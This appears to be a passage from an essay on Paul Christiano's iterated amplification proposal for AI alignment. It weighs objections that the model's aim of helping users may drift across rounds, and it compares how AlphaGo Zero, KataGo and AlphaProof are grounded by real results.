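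This approach is attractive because it does not require a written score for good advice, which a strong search might exploit. But if the first model tries to do what its users want, each round of amplification has to preserve that aim while making the model more capable. Christiano does not think tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would preserve it, but suggests that letting a model "think longer" might. One reader objected that the training step is also a risk, because a network trained to imitate a process with that aim may not acquire the aim itself. Even small departures from the aim in each round would add up.

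Another reader raised what is probably the main objection. Every simulated game of Go ends with a real winner, even if both sides play badly, and this ties the network's value estimates to actual results. A model that answers parts of a question and combines the answers has no such check, so it may become more and more consistent with its own mistakes. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense and more likely to be stable.

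KataGo's weakness against ring attacks strengthens this objection, because the weakness persisted even though every training game had a real winner. A process without final scores would have even less to correct its errors. AlphaProof shows what would answer the objection. It also splits hard problems into parts, but Lean checks that the parts prove the whole. Amplification would need a comparable check for questions that people can't state formally.
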